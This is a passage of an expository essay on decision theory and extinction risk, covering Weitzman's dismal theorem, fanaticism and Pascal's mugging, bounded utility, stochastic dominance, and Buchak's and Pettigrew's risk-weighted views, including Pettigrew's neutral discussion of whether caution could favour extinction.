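The warning could apply to several of the dangers in the extinction literature. In 2009 Weitzman listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, pandemics, asteroids, strangelets and "runaway computer systems" as possible cases. He worried less about asteroids than about the climate because astronomers roughly know how often asteroids strike. By that reasoning, new technologies are more like the climate, since we don't know how often they would cause disasters.

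### Does an infinite price mean an infinite budget?

Millner sorts the objections to the theorem into three groups. Some critics say it has no bearing on cost-benefit analysis, others that the tails aren't fat, and others that the utility function is wrong. He thinks the first two groups can be answered and the third can't.

The first objection is that expected marginal utility gives the price of only the first dollar of protection. Once people have set something aside, consumption can't fall to zero in any future, so the next dollar has a finite price. In the simple example with γ = 2, suppose that whatever people set aside today is certain to reach the future. When a is 2, the first dollar has an infinite price, and it is best to set aside about 23% of today's consumption. When a is 4, the first dollar is worth only two dollars, but the best share is still about 13%, more than half as much.

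The kind of protection also matters. In his later paper, Weitzman considers a measure that raises future consumption by the same percentage whatever happens, so it adds fewer dollars in a ruined world than in a rich one. When a and γ are both 2, raising all future consumption by 1% is worth giving up 2% of today's, even though a guaranteed future dollar would have an infinite price.

Nordhaus points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes or make them less bad, those outcomes shouldn't affect which policy we choose, no matter how terrible they are.

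Millner replies to this group that nobody can guarantee the delivery of goods to a ruined world. In his model, spending instead makes the worst outcomes less likely. The best budget is finite if spending can make those outcomes rare enough; otherwise, expected utility stays infinitely negative however much is spent. He shows that this can happen with γ just above 1.5, using the damage estimates in Nordhaus's own climate model and a standard account of how warming responds to carbon dioxide.

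### Are the tails really fat?

Weitzman assumed about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", having started from an average of the upper limits in 22 studies. Nordhaus objects that such an average gives an imprecise study as much weight as a precise one. In Nordhaus's example, the same quantity is estimated from one group of 10 observations and another of 10,000. Averaging the two groups' upper limits gives 0.36, but pooling all the observations gives a limit of 0.02.

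Nordhaus also thinks that scientists know more than the theorem assumes. They understand much of the physics, and he used records from Antarctic ice to suggest an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He argues that the result is no longer infinite with such a limit.

Millner agrees that warming by any given date may be limited, but a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage. In the models that critics relied on, people would still be consuming something when the average temperature was high enough to boil blood. If consumption would instead fall to zero at some temperature the planet could reach, expected utility would again be infinitely bad, even without a fat tail, because any chance of zero consumption is enough when γ is 1 or more.

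An upper limit like Nordhaus's may be hard to find for other dangers. There is no record comparable to ice cores, for example, that shows how much damage an engineered pandemic could do.

### When poverty scores worse than death

The third group of objections concerns the utility of zero consumption. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should be willing to pay that to avoid any chance of an impact, even 1 in 10 to the power of a million.

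Jones's models of AI risk use the same family of utility functions but don't have this problem, because they give death a utility of zero. However, the utility of being alive still has no lower bound as consumption falls. With the function 7 − 1/c, the utility of a year of life falls from 6 at today's consumption to −3 at a tenth of it and −93 at a hundredth. If everyone ended up living on a hundredth of today's consumption, the loss would be 99 per person, compared with 6 if everyone died. By this measure, extreme poverty for everyone is more than 16 times as bad as extinction. A planner who used it would spend more to prevent a famine that left everyone alive at that level of consumption than to prevent one that killed everyone.

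Few people would agree, and the planner also ignores the fact that nobody can live on almost nothing. Millner thinks it absurd to let consumption fall to zero without letting the population fall too. He suggests multiplying each survivor's utility, measured from a minimum level that makes a life worth adding, by the number of survivors. With γ = 2, the total stays finite if the number of survivors falls faster than consumption per person.

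A simpler correction, following Weitzman, is to stop marginal utility from rising once consumption falls to a set floor. The next table applies this to the earlier simple example with γ = 2. The last row adds an even fatter tail, in which consumption has a one-in-ten chance of falling below a tenth.

| a | Floor at 1/1,000 of today's consumption | Floor at 1/100 | Floor at 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
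| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1,999 | 199 | 13 |

The results are no longer infinite. The level of the floor makes no difference in the top row, but in the bottom row, lowering it from a seventh to a thousandth multiplies the price of protection by about 150. Weitzman was therefore right that the floor can determine the answer, but only if the tail is very fat.

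More detailed climate models show the same sensitivity. Conte and Kelly describe one in which it is worth paying 10% of consumption a year to prevent all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of today's level. If the floor is one ten-millionth of today's level, it is worth paying 99%. They add that the difference may not matter in practice. According to an estimate they cite, eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output, so it would be worth paying for with either floor.

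Weitzman considered such limits arbitrary. Millner answers that the standard utility curve is just as arbitrary, and that economists use it mostly out of habit. He prefers to add a constant to consumption before calculating utility, which gives a smooth curve whose marginal utility stays finite at zero consumption. In his example, raising the constant from 0.001 to 1 cuts the price of protection by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further makes little difference. Weitzman later called Millner's overall assessment fair.

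This still leaves the question of whose curve to use. Millner shows that even if every person's utility function has a lower limit, the sum of those functions can have none, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate it. In his example, some people exceed any level of risk aversion one could name, which could not be true of a real population.

Even when nothing is worse than death, the risk of a smaller disaster can matter more than the risk of extinction. Suppose the project in the running example also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of halving everyone's consumption. With utility 7 − 1/c, halving consumption lowers utility from 6 to 5, so the expected loss is 100 millionths per person. The one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds 6 millionths. The agency should therefore worry more about the smaller accident if only people now alive count. But if future people count too, and humanity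 could otherwise expect 1,000 more centuries like this one and would recover from the smaller accident within a century, the expected loss from extinction would be 60 times as large.

### Several disasters at once

A government that takes these risks seriously will have a long list of disasters to prevent. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that it can't decide about each one separately, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one alone would be.

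For example, suppose there are five possible disasters, at most one of which will occur. Each has a 5% chance of cutting the next generation's consumption to a quarter, and the present generation can prevent each one by giving up 10% of its own consumption. The two generations are the same size and count equally. If utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and its normal level is 1, a fall to a quarter lowers utility from 6 to 3, so preventing one disaster raises the next generation's expected utility by 0.15.

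| Disasters prevented | Utility lost now | Expected utility gained later | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The gains add up, but the costs rise faster, because each payment makes people poorer and so makes the next one harder to bear. The best choice is to prevent two disasters. A government that assessed each measure on its own would approve all five, which is worse than approving none. For the same reason, preventing one disaster is worth up to 13% of consumption, but preventing all five is worth 43% rather than five times 13%, or 65%.

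This matters only when the total cost is large. On the same curve, people now alive should give up 0.0006% of their consumption to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A government could fund many measures at that cost without making people noticeably poorer, so it can safely judge them one at a time.

The example counts only lost consumption, but it can also include deaths. A disaster that kills half the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged reduces utility by an average of 3 per person, the same as one that cuts everyone's consumption to a quarter. A government could therefore put both on the same list.

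Extinction is harder to compare with the other disasters because it changes what preventing them is worth. If there is a 20% chance that everyone dies before the next generation is born, each of the other measures loses a fifth of its expected benefit. Preventing the other disasters also makes preventing extinction more valuable, even though the measures compete for money. With all five disasters still possible, the next generation's expected utility is 5.25 instead of 6, so saving it from extinction is worth 12.5% less.

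## Objection: tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can control every decision

Under expected utility theory, a very unlikely outcome can settle a decision if the stakes are high enough. That is sensible when the outcome is a house fire, but the same reasoning applies however small the probability is. If utility has no upper limit, then for any certain benefit with utility v and any probability p above zero, there is a possible prize with utility above v/p, and a chance p of that prize is better than the certain benefit. If every life counts equally, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ lives is better than saving a million people for certain.

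Philosophers call this view fanaticism. A few accept it, notably Wilkinson (2022) in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, but many treat it as a reason to look for another theory. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen 2025) compares a charity that is certain to save one life with one that has a 1-in-10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected lives saved has to choose it and let one person die, even though it will almost certainly save no one. According to a *Summary* of Wilkinson's article, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most.

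### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a story he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. In Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has no weapon, so he promises Blaise Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't put the chance at exactly zero, and whatever chance he names, the mugger can promise more. If Pascal gives the man one chance in 10¹⁵ of being honest, a promise to save 10¹⁸ lives is worth 1,000 lives in expectation.

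Pascal could answer that bigger promises are harder to believe. But this justifies keeping his wallet only if the probability falls faster than the promise grows. If the chance of saving N lives is 1 in N, every promise is worth one life in expectation, which is still worth more than the wallet. If the chance is 1 in N², a promise of 1,000 lives is worth a thousandth of a life and a promise of a million is worth a millionth. There is some reason to expect the probability to fall at least as fast as 1 in N, because if one person's choice decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position.

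This may be a good answer to muggers, but it doesn't resolve fanaticism, where the probability is fixed and the only question is whether a large enough prize can make up for it. It also works less well for physical hazards than for promises. A mugger can name any number he likes, but asteroids don't become rarer when someone calculates how many people might live after a near miss. The size of the future does affect how believable it is, though, because, as Thorstad showed, a future of a billion years requires the risk of extinction to fall a long way and stay low.

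### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why it is hard to reject fanaticism and keep everything else. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years, with a probability 0.1% lower than before, and keeps making similar offers.

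| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 excellent trades, the person dies that night. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any good outcome that is certain.
2. Assume that a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
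3. There is then always another trade worth making, and a finite number of trades brings the probability as close to zero as anyone likes.
4. If each gamble is better than the one before and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain outcome.

The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who rejects it must reject either the assumption in step 2 or transitivity, the assumption in step 4. They call rejecting step 2 timidity. At some point in the chain, a timid person turns down any increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a 0.1% drop in its probability. If someone rejects transitivity instead, all 50,000 trades can be improvements even though the last ticket is worse than the first. That person might pay for each trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

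Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity, which may seem the least painful choice, is worse than it looks. A raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people shows why. Suppose the prize is changed so that, if the raffle is won, it saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people the other time. Hardly anyone would object, since the worst result of winning is one life fewer. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one more life from the unlucky case. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who thinks the original raffle is at least as good as this one has to object to one of those changes.

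### A ceiling on utility

Within expected utility theory, timidity amounts to an upper limit on utility. Once an outcome is close to the limit, no improvement can be worth much risk. The limit defeats the mugger's argument, because making an already huge promise larger adds little or no utility.

A limit on utility can lower or raise the weight given to extinction risk, depending on whether people already expect a long future or only hope to gain one. Let the utility of N future lives be N/(N + 1 trillion), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If humanity would otherwise have only 40 billion more lives, adding 8,000 for certain is better than any chance below about 1 in 130 million of a longer future, even an endless one. But if humanity can already expect Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives, extinction would destroy nearly all the utility there is, while 8,000 deaths would hardly lower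 it. The project's one-in-a-million risk of extinction is then about 12.5 billion times as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Without the limit, it would be only 1.25 million times as bad, so someone who adopts a limit to give extinction less weight could end up giving it more.

The drawback is that further increases to very large stakes eventually stop mattering. With 10 quadrillion lives ahead, this evaluator would refuse a 0.02% risk of extinction in exchange for a future a trillion times as long. Many people would agree, but fewer would accept what Beckstead and Thomas conclude about a coin toss. One option gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first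 option is better.

A limit on total value can also make distant events relevant, because the value of another life depends on how many there are already. If people long dead or in other galaxies count towards the total, someone deciding whether to save lives today would need to know about them. A limit can even favour acting on a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that its happy past was made up. If the past really was happy, the world is near the limit and helping everyone adds almost nothing. It could then be better to choose a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true than one that helps everyone if it is false.

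### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton defend versions of this idea. Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a usable rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin, and so would each rule after it, until people could ignore everything. Monton argues that someone who lives only once doesn't have enough time for fanatical gambles to pay off. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and across enough choices even fanatical gambles will pay off. That reply applies better to charities than to extinction, which can happen only once.

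A more practical problem is deciding what counts as one outcome. An agency that ignores anything less likely than one in ten million would have to count the project's one-in-a-million risk of extinction. But if it lists extinction in each of the next 520 weeks as a separate outcome, each has a chance of about 1 in 520 million, and the agency can ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas find the same problem with ten years of happy life, which could go in countless slightly different ways.

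They suggest a repair that ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing extinction into weeks then makes no difference. But the cut-off produces an absurd jump. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The repair also still favours fanatical gambles above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a big enough prize beats any certain good.

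Kosonen also lists money pumps among the problems that alternatives to fanaticism face. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have had for free. Suppose the project kills everyone only if a leak occurs and then spreads, and each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000,000, so an agency that ignores anything below 1 in 500,000 ignores this risk when it approves the project. If a leak occurs, the chance of extinction rises to 1 in 1,000, and the agency would pay $10 billion for emergency containment. Before the leak, it regards that future payment as an expected loss of $10 million with no benefit. It would therefore pay a contractor $5 million now never to offer containment, although it could decline the offer later for free.

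Another proposal is to ignore only outcomes we know will not happen. Physicists who knew that RHIC couldn't make a dangerous strangelet could then have disregarded every upper bound on the risk. But much of the argument about RHIC was over whether they knew this.

### When other uncertainty makes a gamble better

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, requires much less of a rational person, only that they respect stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a coin toss that saves either one or three people dominates a coin toss that saves either one or two.

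This seems too weak to settle much. For example, neither saving one life for certain nor a 10% chance of saving 20 dominates the other. That can change when the evaluator includes everything else that might happen. Suppose events elsewhere will save or end some number of lives regardless of the choice. Zero is the most likely number, and each further life in either direction is 1% less likely than the one before, so the typical number is about 100 lives saved or lost. The table gives the chance that the total reaches each of three levels under these two options and a more extreme gamble.

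| Total lives saved | One life for certain | 10% chance of 20 lives | 0.5% chance of a trillion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least −100 | 82.0% | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| At least 0 | 50.7% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| At least 100 | 18.6% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

The 10% gamble now dominates the certain life because it is more likely to bring the total up to any given level. Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if events elsewhere leave the total exactly one life short of that level. Winning the gamble makes the difference if they leave it anywhere from one to 20 lives short, which is always at least 18 times as likely. Even with only a 10% chance of winning, the gamble is therefore at least 1.8 times as likely as the certain life to make the difference.

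The extreme gamble saves 5 billion lives in expectation but doesn't dominate the other option. At the lower levels, falling short by any amount is only about 100 times as likely as falling short by exactly one life, so a prize with less than a 1% chance can't make up for that, however large it is. Since neither option dominates, Tarsney's rule permits either choice.

Wider uncertainty lowers this limit. If events elsewhere typically made a difference of a billion lives, the limit would be about one in a billion. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks people are so unsure how much life the universe contains that dominance requires taking many gambles with chances as small as one in a billion, and probably smaller. Tarsney's rule therefore agrees with expected value in most ordinary decisions, but gives no guidance about more extreme ones. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) calls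 this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because under it, refusing an extreme gamble is no better than accepting it.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's answer

Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is better than accepting any of these consequences. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism must be wrong, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

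Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism can't treat large and small numbers alike. Suppose no prize with a one-in-a-million chance is better than saving 1,000 people for certain, but a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million people is better than saving one for certain. If multiplying every number of lives by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion is better than saving 1,000 for certain, which contradicts the first assumption. Opponents who treat all numbers alike can avoid this only by saying that no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest certain benefit. There must then be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as anyone likes, where no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. A believer in bounded utility would accept that the size of the numbers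 matters and reject Wilkinson's demand that it shouldn't.

Wilkinson's favourite argument uses the stochastic dominance result. Someone might deny that a remote chance of saving a vast number of people is better than saving one for certain. Historians know little about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If this person's uncertainty about it is wide enough and has the right shape, the remote gamble dominates, and they have to call it better. But they could spend years on archaeology and learn exactly how well people lived there. Whatever they learned, their uncertainty would be gone and they would no longer call the gamble better. Wilkinson finds it irrational to make a choice now that every possible discovery would undermine. The person could avoid this only by letting facts about ancient civilizations change how they rank the options, which seems equally strange.

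Russell replies that fanatics violate the same principle. In his example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, saving two lives if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected number, so the expected number is infinite, and a fanatic who counts lives equally prefers playing the game to any result it could have. A second game uses a separate coin and saves one more life than the first would for the same number of tosses. The second game is therefore better by stochastic dominance. But once the fanatic learns the second game's result, whatever it is, they would rather play the first game.

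Kosonen describes how to make money from this. A fanatic who owns the second game knows that, after learning its result, they will pay $100 to swap it for the first. To prevent that swap, they pay $50 now to keep the second game, which they already own.

It is tempting to dismiss Russell's argument because it needs infinitely many possible results, but Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument needs them too. A different argument for fanaticism does not. One option saves one life for certain and the other has a 40% chance of saving three. On a distant planet, events that neither option affects will save nobody if the gamble wins. If it loses, they will save one or two people, and the overall chance of each is 30%. Across both planets, the options compare like this:

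| Total lives saved | With the certain option | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% |

The gamble dominates, so anyone who thinks the distant planet is irrelevant should prefer the gamble even when the planet is left out. With a longer list of possible results on that planet, the argument works for any probability, however small.

Russell doubts the principle that distant places are irrelevant. He proves that it contradicts stochastic dominance when there are infinitely many possible results and a life counts the same wherever it is, and he asks why anyone should still trust it in finite cases. An evaluator who is sure that only finitely many people could ever live may have an answer. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident of any position, and Kosonen also considers the debate inconclusive. It has continued in *Ethics*, which published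 Wilkinson's defence and then *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024).

### Is extinction risk a long shot?

If only people now alive count, extinction can't kill more than 8 billion people, so the expected number of deaths is negligible when the probability is small enough. Kent wanted the annual extinction risk from colliders to be below 10⁻¹⁵. At $10 million per life, removing a risk of that size is worth $80.

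In 2003 Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ people. As Russell explains, Bostrom's most conservative estimate implied that cutting existential risk by 1 in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Anyone who chose the risk reduction would almost certainly give up 100,000 lives for nothing.

Defenders of work on extinction risk answer that the real probabilities are nothing like that small. In the last two AI Impacts surveys, the median answers for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI were 5% and then 10%. Critics reply that the relevant number is the chance that one person's action makes the difference, which really is tiny. The critics are right that the change in probability is what counts, but a government and a citizen can change it by very different amounts. In the running example,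 suppose a citizen's campaign would make the government 1 in 100,000 more likely to cancel the project:

| Action | Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, present people only | Expected lives saved if extinction would cost 80 trillion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government cancels the project | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 million |
| The citizen campaigns against it | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 800 |

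The government can justify cancelling the project without fanaticism. People already pay for protection against one-in-a-million risks to themselves, and this risk threatens everybody. With AI, the change in risk could be even larger. Shulman and Thornley's package for governments would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, for up to $400 billion. A $1,000 donation towards it would, in proportion, cut the risk by only 1 in 400 billion.

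Acting on even the citizen's chance looks less fanatical when compared with the effort required. Saving 0.08 lives in expectation is worth $800,000 at $10 million per life, without counting anyone not yet born. If the campaign takes a week, it is a good use of time for anyone who cares about strangers and accepts the odds. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good would choose differently, but might also decide not to vote for the same reason.

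Ignoring small probabilities doesn't necessarily excuse the citizen either. If the chance of extinction from all causes is 10%, extinction is too likely to ignore, so even a slight reduction in that chance counts in full. The citizen can ignore the reduction only by treating "extinction that my campaign would have prevented" as a separate outcome, which is the grouping problem again. Bounded utility doesn't automatically excuse the citizen, because it limits the stakes but still weights every change in probability proportionally.

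Fanaticism has more influence on how the government values the future. With 90% credence in a constant 20% risk per century and 10% in a future of 80 trillion lives, the project's expected loss was about 8 million lives. Adding a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity will spread through space and have 10³⁰ lives raises the expected loss to about 10¹⁵ lives, nearly all of it from a future that the evaluator considers almost impossible.

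The government can check whether this matters by repeating the calculation without that future. The project is worse than 8,000 certain deaths either way, so officials needn't settle the argument about fanaticism. But if the project would also save 100 million lives for certain, it would be worthwhile when that future is left out and unacceptable when it is included. The decision would then depend entirely on whether a one-in-a-billion credence should outweigh everything else.

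## Objection: expected utility leaves out caution and consent

Someone who has decided how to treat tiny probabilities may still think expected utility permits too much risk when probabilities are ordinary. It weights each outcome only by its probability, so extinction gets no extra weight for being the worst possible outcome. It also leaves out who takes the risk and whether the people exposed to it have agreed.

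### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that gives bad outcomes more weight without changing how bad they are. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) describes a man choosing between a dull but stable job (utility 4) and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's.

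Another way to get 4.01 is to start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement. The man is sure of at least 1, and he has an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1:

1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01.

Buchak replaces each of these probabilities p with r(p), where r is a risk function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives

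1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.10,

so he should take the stable job. In general, if the utilities from worst to best are u₁ to uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

A curved utility function can make people cautious too, but it can't account for some common choices. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which a ticket drawn from 100 decides the prize:

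| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A but C to D. No utility function allows both preferences, because A and B differ only on the last 11 tickets, where A matches C and B matches D. Together, the preferences violate Independence, one of the four axioms of expected utility. But Buchak's theory allows both. For example, if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, squaring the probabilities gives scores of 1 for B, 0.99 for A, 0.02 for C and 0.012 for D.

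Buchak thinks such preferences are rational. Some defenders of expected utility answer that people are avoiding the regret they would feel if they gave up a guaranteed million and drew ticket 100. They count that regret as part of the outcome's utility. Regret would not justify extra caution about extinction, since nobody would be left to feel it.

In the running example, let utility be 1 if everyone survives and 0 if humanity goes extinct, with every death counting equally. Squaring the probability of survival gives 0.999999², or about 0.999998, so the project's loss is about two millionths, equivalent to about 16,000 certain deaths. According to Mogensen, Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the bottom half of outcomes as about the top half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Raising probabilities to the power of 2.6 gives that weighting and makes the project about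 as bad as 21,000 certain deaths. The logarithmic curve for Parfit's view produced a much larger increase.

### Pettigrew's case for extinction

Greater caution doesn't always favour survival. Suppose that humanity's survival would bring a future with a utility of 10 with probability 0.6 and one with a utility of −10 with probability 0.4, while extinction has a utility of 0. The expected utility of survival is +2. If r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is

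−10 + (0.6² × 20) = −2.8,

which is worse than extinction.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which one unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
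| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of a painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility. But if r(p) = p^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is the better choice.

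The risk function shrinks the weight of unlikely good outcomes. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, but the function cuts its weight to about 1 in 32 million and raises the weight of the miserable future to about 1 in 7 million.

Pettigrew's result depends on a long happy future being very unlikely. If its probability were 50% and the miserable future's were 0.5%, the ratio would still be 100 to 1, but the exponent in the risk function would have to exceed 7 to favour the Quiet End Foundation. That is far above the 2.6 that matches Buchak's limit. Most people who work to prevent extinction presumably think a good future is more likely than 1 in 100,000.

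Strangely, the theory also implies that the cautious evaluator in the simple example with futures worth 10 and −10, who prefers certain extinction to survival, should still reject the one-in-a-million project. The project lowers the chance of the good future by 0.6 millionths and that of the bad future by only 0.4 millionths. Squaring gives these two changes almost the same weight near a probability of 0.6, so the score falls by 2.4 millionths from −2.8. Under expected utility, anyone who thought certain extinction better than survival would also welcome a small chance of it.

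Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that even a very cautious person would have good reason to prevent a miserable future by hastening extinction. It would be better to replace that future with a good one, such as by working against permanent totalitarianism. A painless end is also unrealistic, because people would be more likely to cause extinction through war, dangerous weapons or reckless technology, all of which could leave survivors in misery.

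Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also imagine two planets, ours and another, that share a 70% chance of becoming utopias, each with a utility of 100, and a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, each with a utility of −100. With squared probabilities, extinction is better than this gamble for either planet. Humanity could go extinct now, which scores −2, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilization on the other planet as well, which scores −15.5. An evaluator who thinks both planets would be better off extinct should therefore prefer that humanity go extinct now rather than wait for a chance to end civilization on both.

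Pettigrew expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a reason to reject the ethical views he started from. He remains neutral himself, and doesn't say that anyone should hasten extinction.

### Whose caution should count?

Pettigrew argues that a donor's own attitude to risk may not be the one that matters. He describes eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a climb on which a fall would badly injure them all. She knows that five of the group, including herself, would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, the same principle might require even a bold donor to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

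Buchak has a stricter rule for choosing on someone else's behalf. If the chooser doesn't know the person's attitude to risk, they should assume it is the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because it would forbid a choice even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object to the risk. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations if the great majority think the benefits outweigh the danger, even if some reasonable people disagree.

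Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hikers case more simply by saying that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Their explanation also covers cases that Pettigrew's principle has trouble with. A surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient usually is. Giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash also seems fine, since it can't harm them, but Pettigrew can allow this only by limiting his principle to harmful risks.

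Future people make the principle harder to apply, because today's decisions affect how cautious they will be. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, with equal chances of a very happy life and a very unhappy one, or a different child in her thirties whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious, with an attitude to risk that favours the safe life the woman could have created instead. The second would grow up bold, with an attitude that favours the gamble. The principle therefore implies that whichever child she has, she should have made the other choice.

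Mogensen objects to the order of Pettigrew's calculation, which adds up everyone's welfare first and then applies caution to the total. He argues that an evaluator should respect people's attitudes to risk by working out how good a gamble is for each person and then combining the results. But he points out that this order can't handle extinction. A person who exists only if humanity survives has no level of welfare in the other outcomes, so there is no answer to how good the gamble is for them.

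Pettigrew replies with an example in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of utility for certain, or they can face a gamble that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing, with even odds on who gets the 5. Both are cautious enough to prefer the certain 2, but the gamble always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so a total utilitarian has to choose it against the wishes of both. Pettigrew accepts this. He thinks the chooser has to justify to them the attitude to risk used in the calculation, not the resulting choice. That makes his view consistent, but it weakens the argument from the hikers, whose leader seemed right to turn back because some of the group would have objected to the climb itself.

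### When nobody knows the probability

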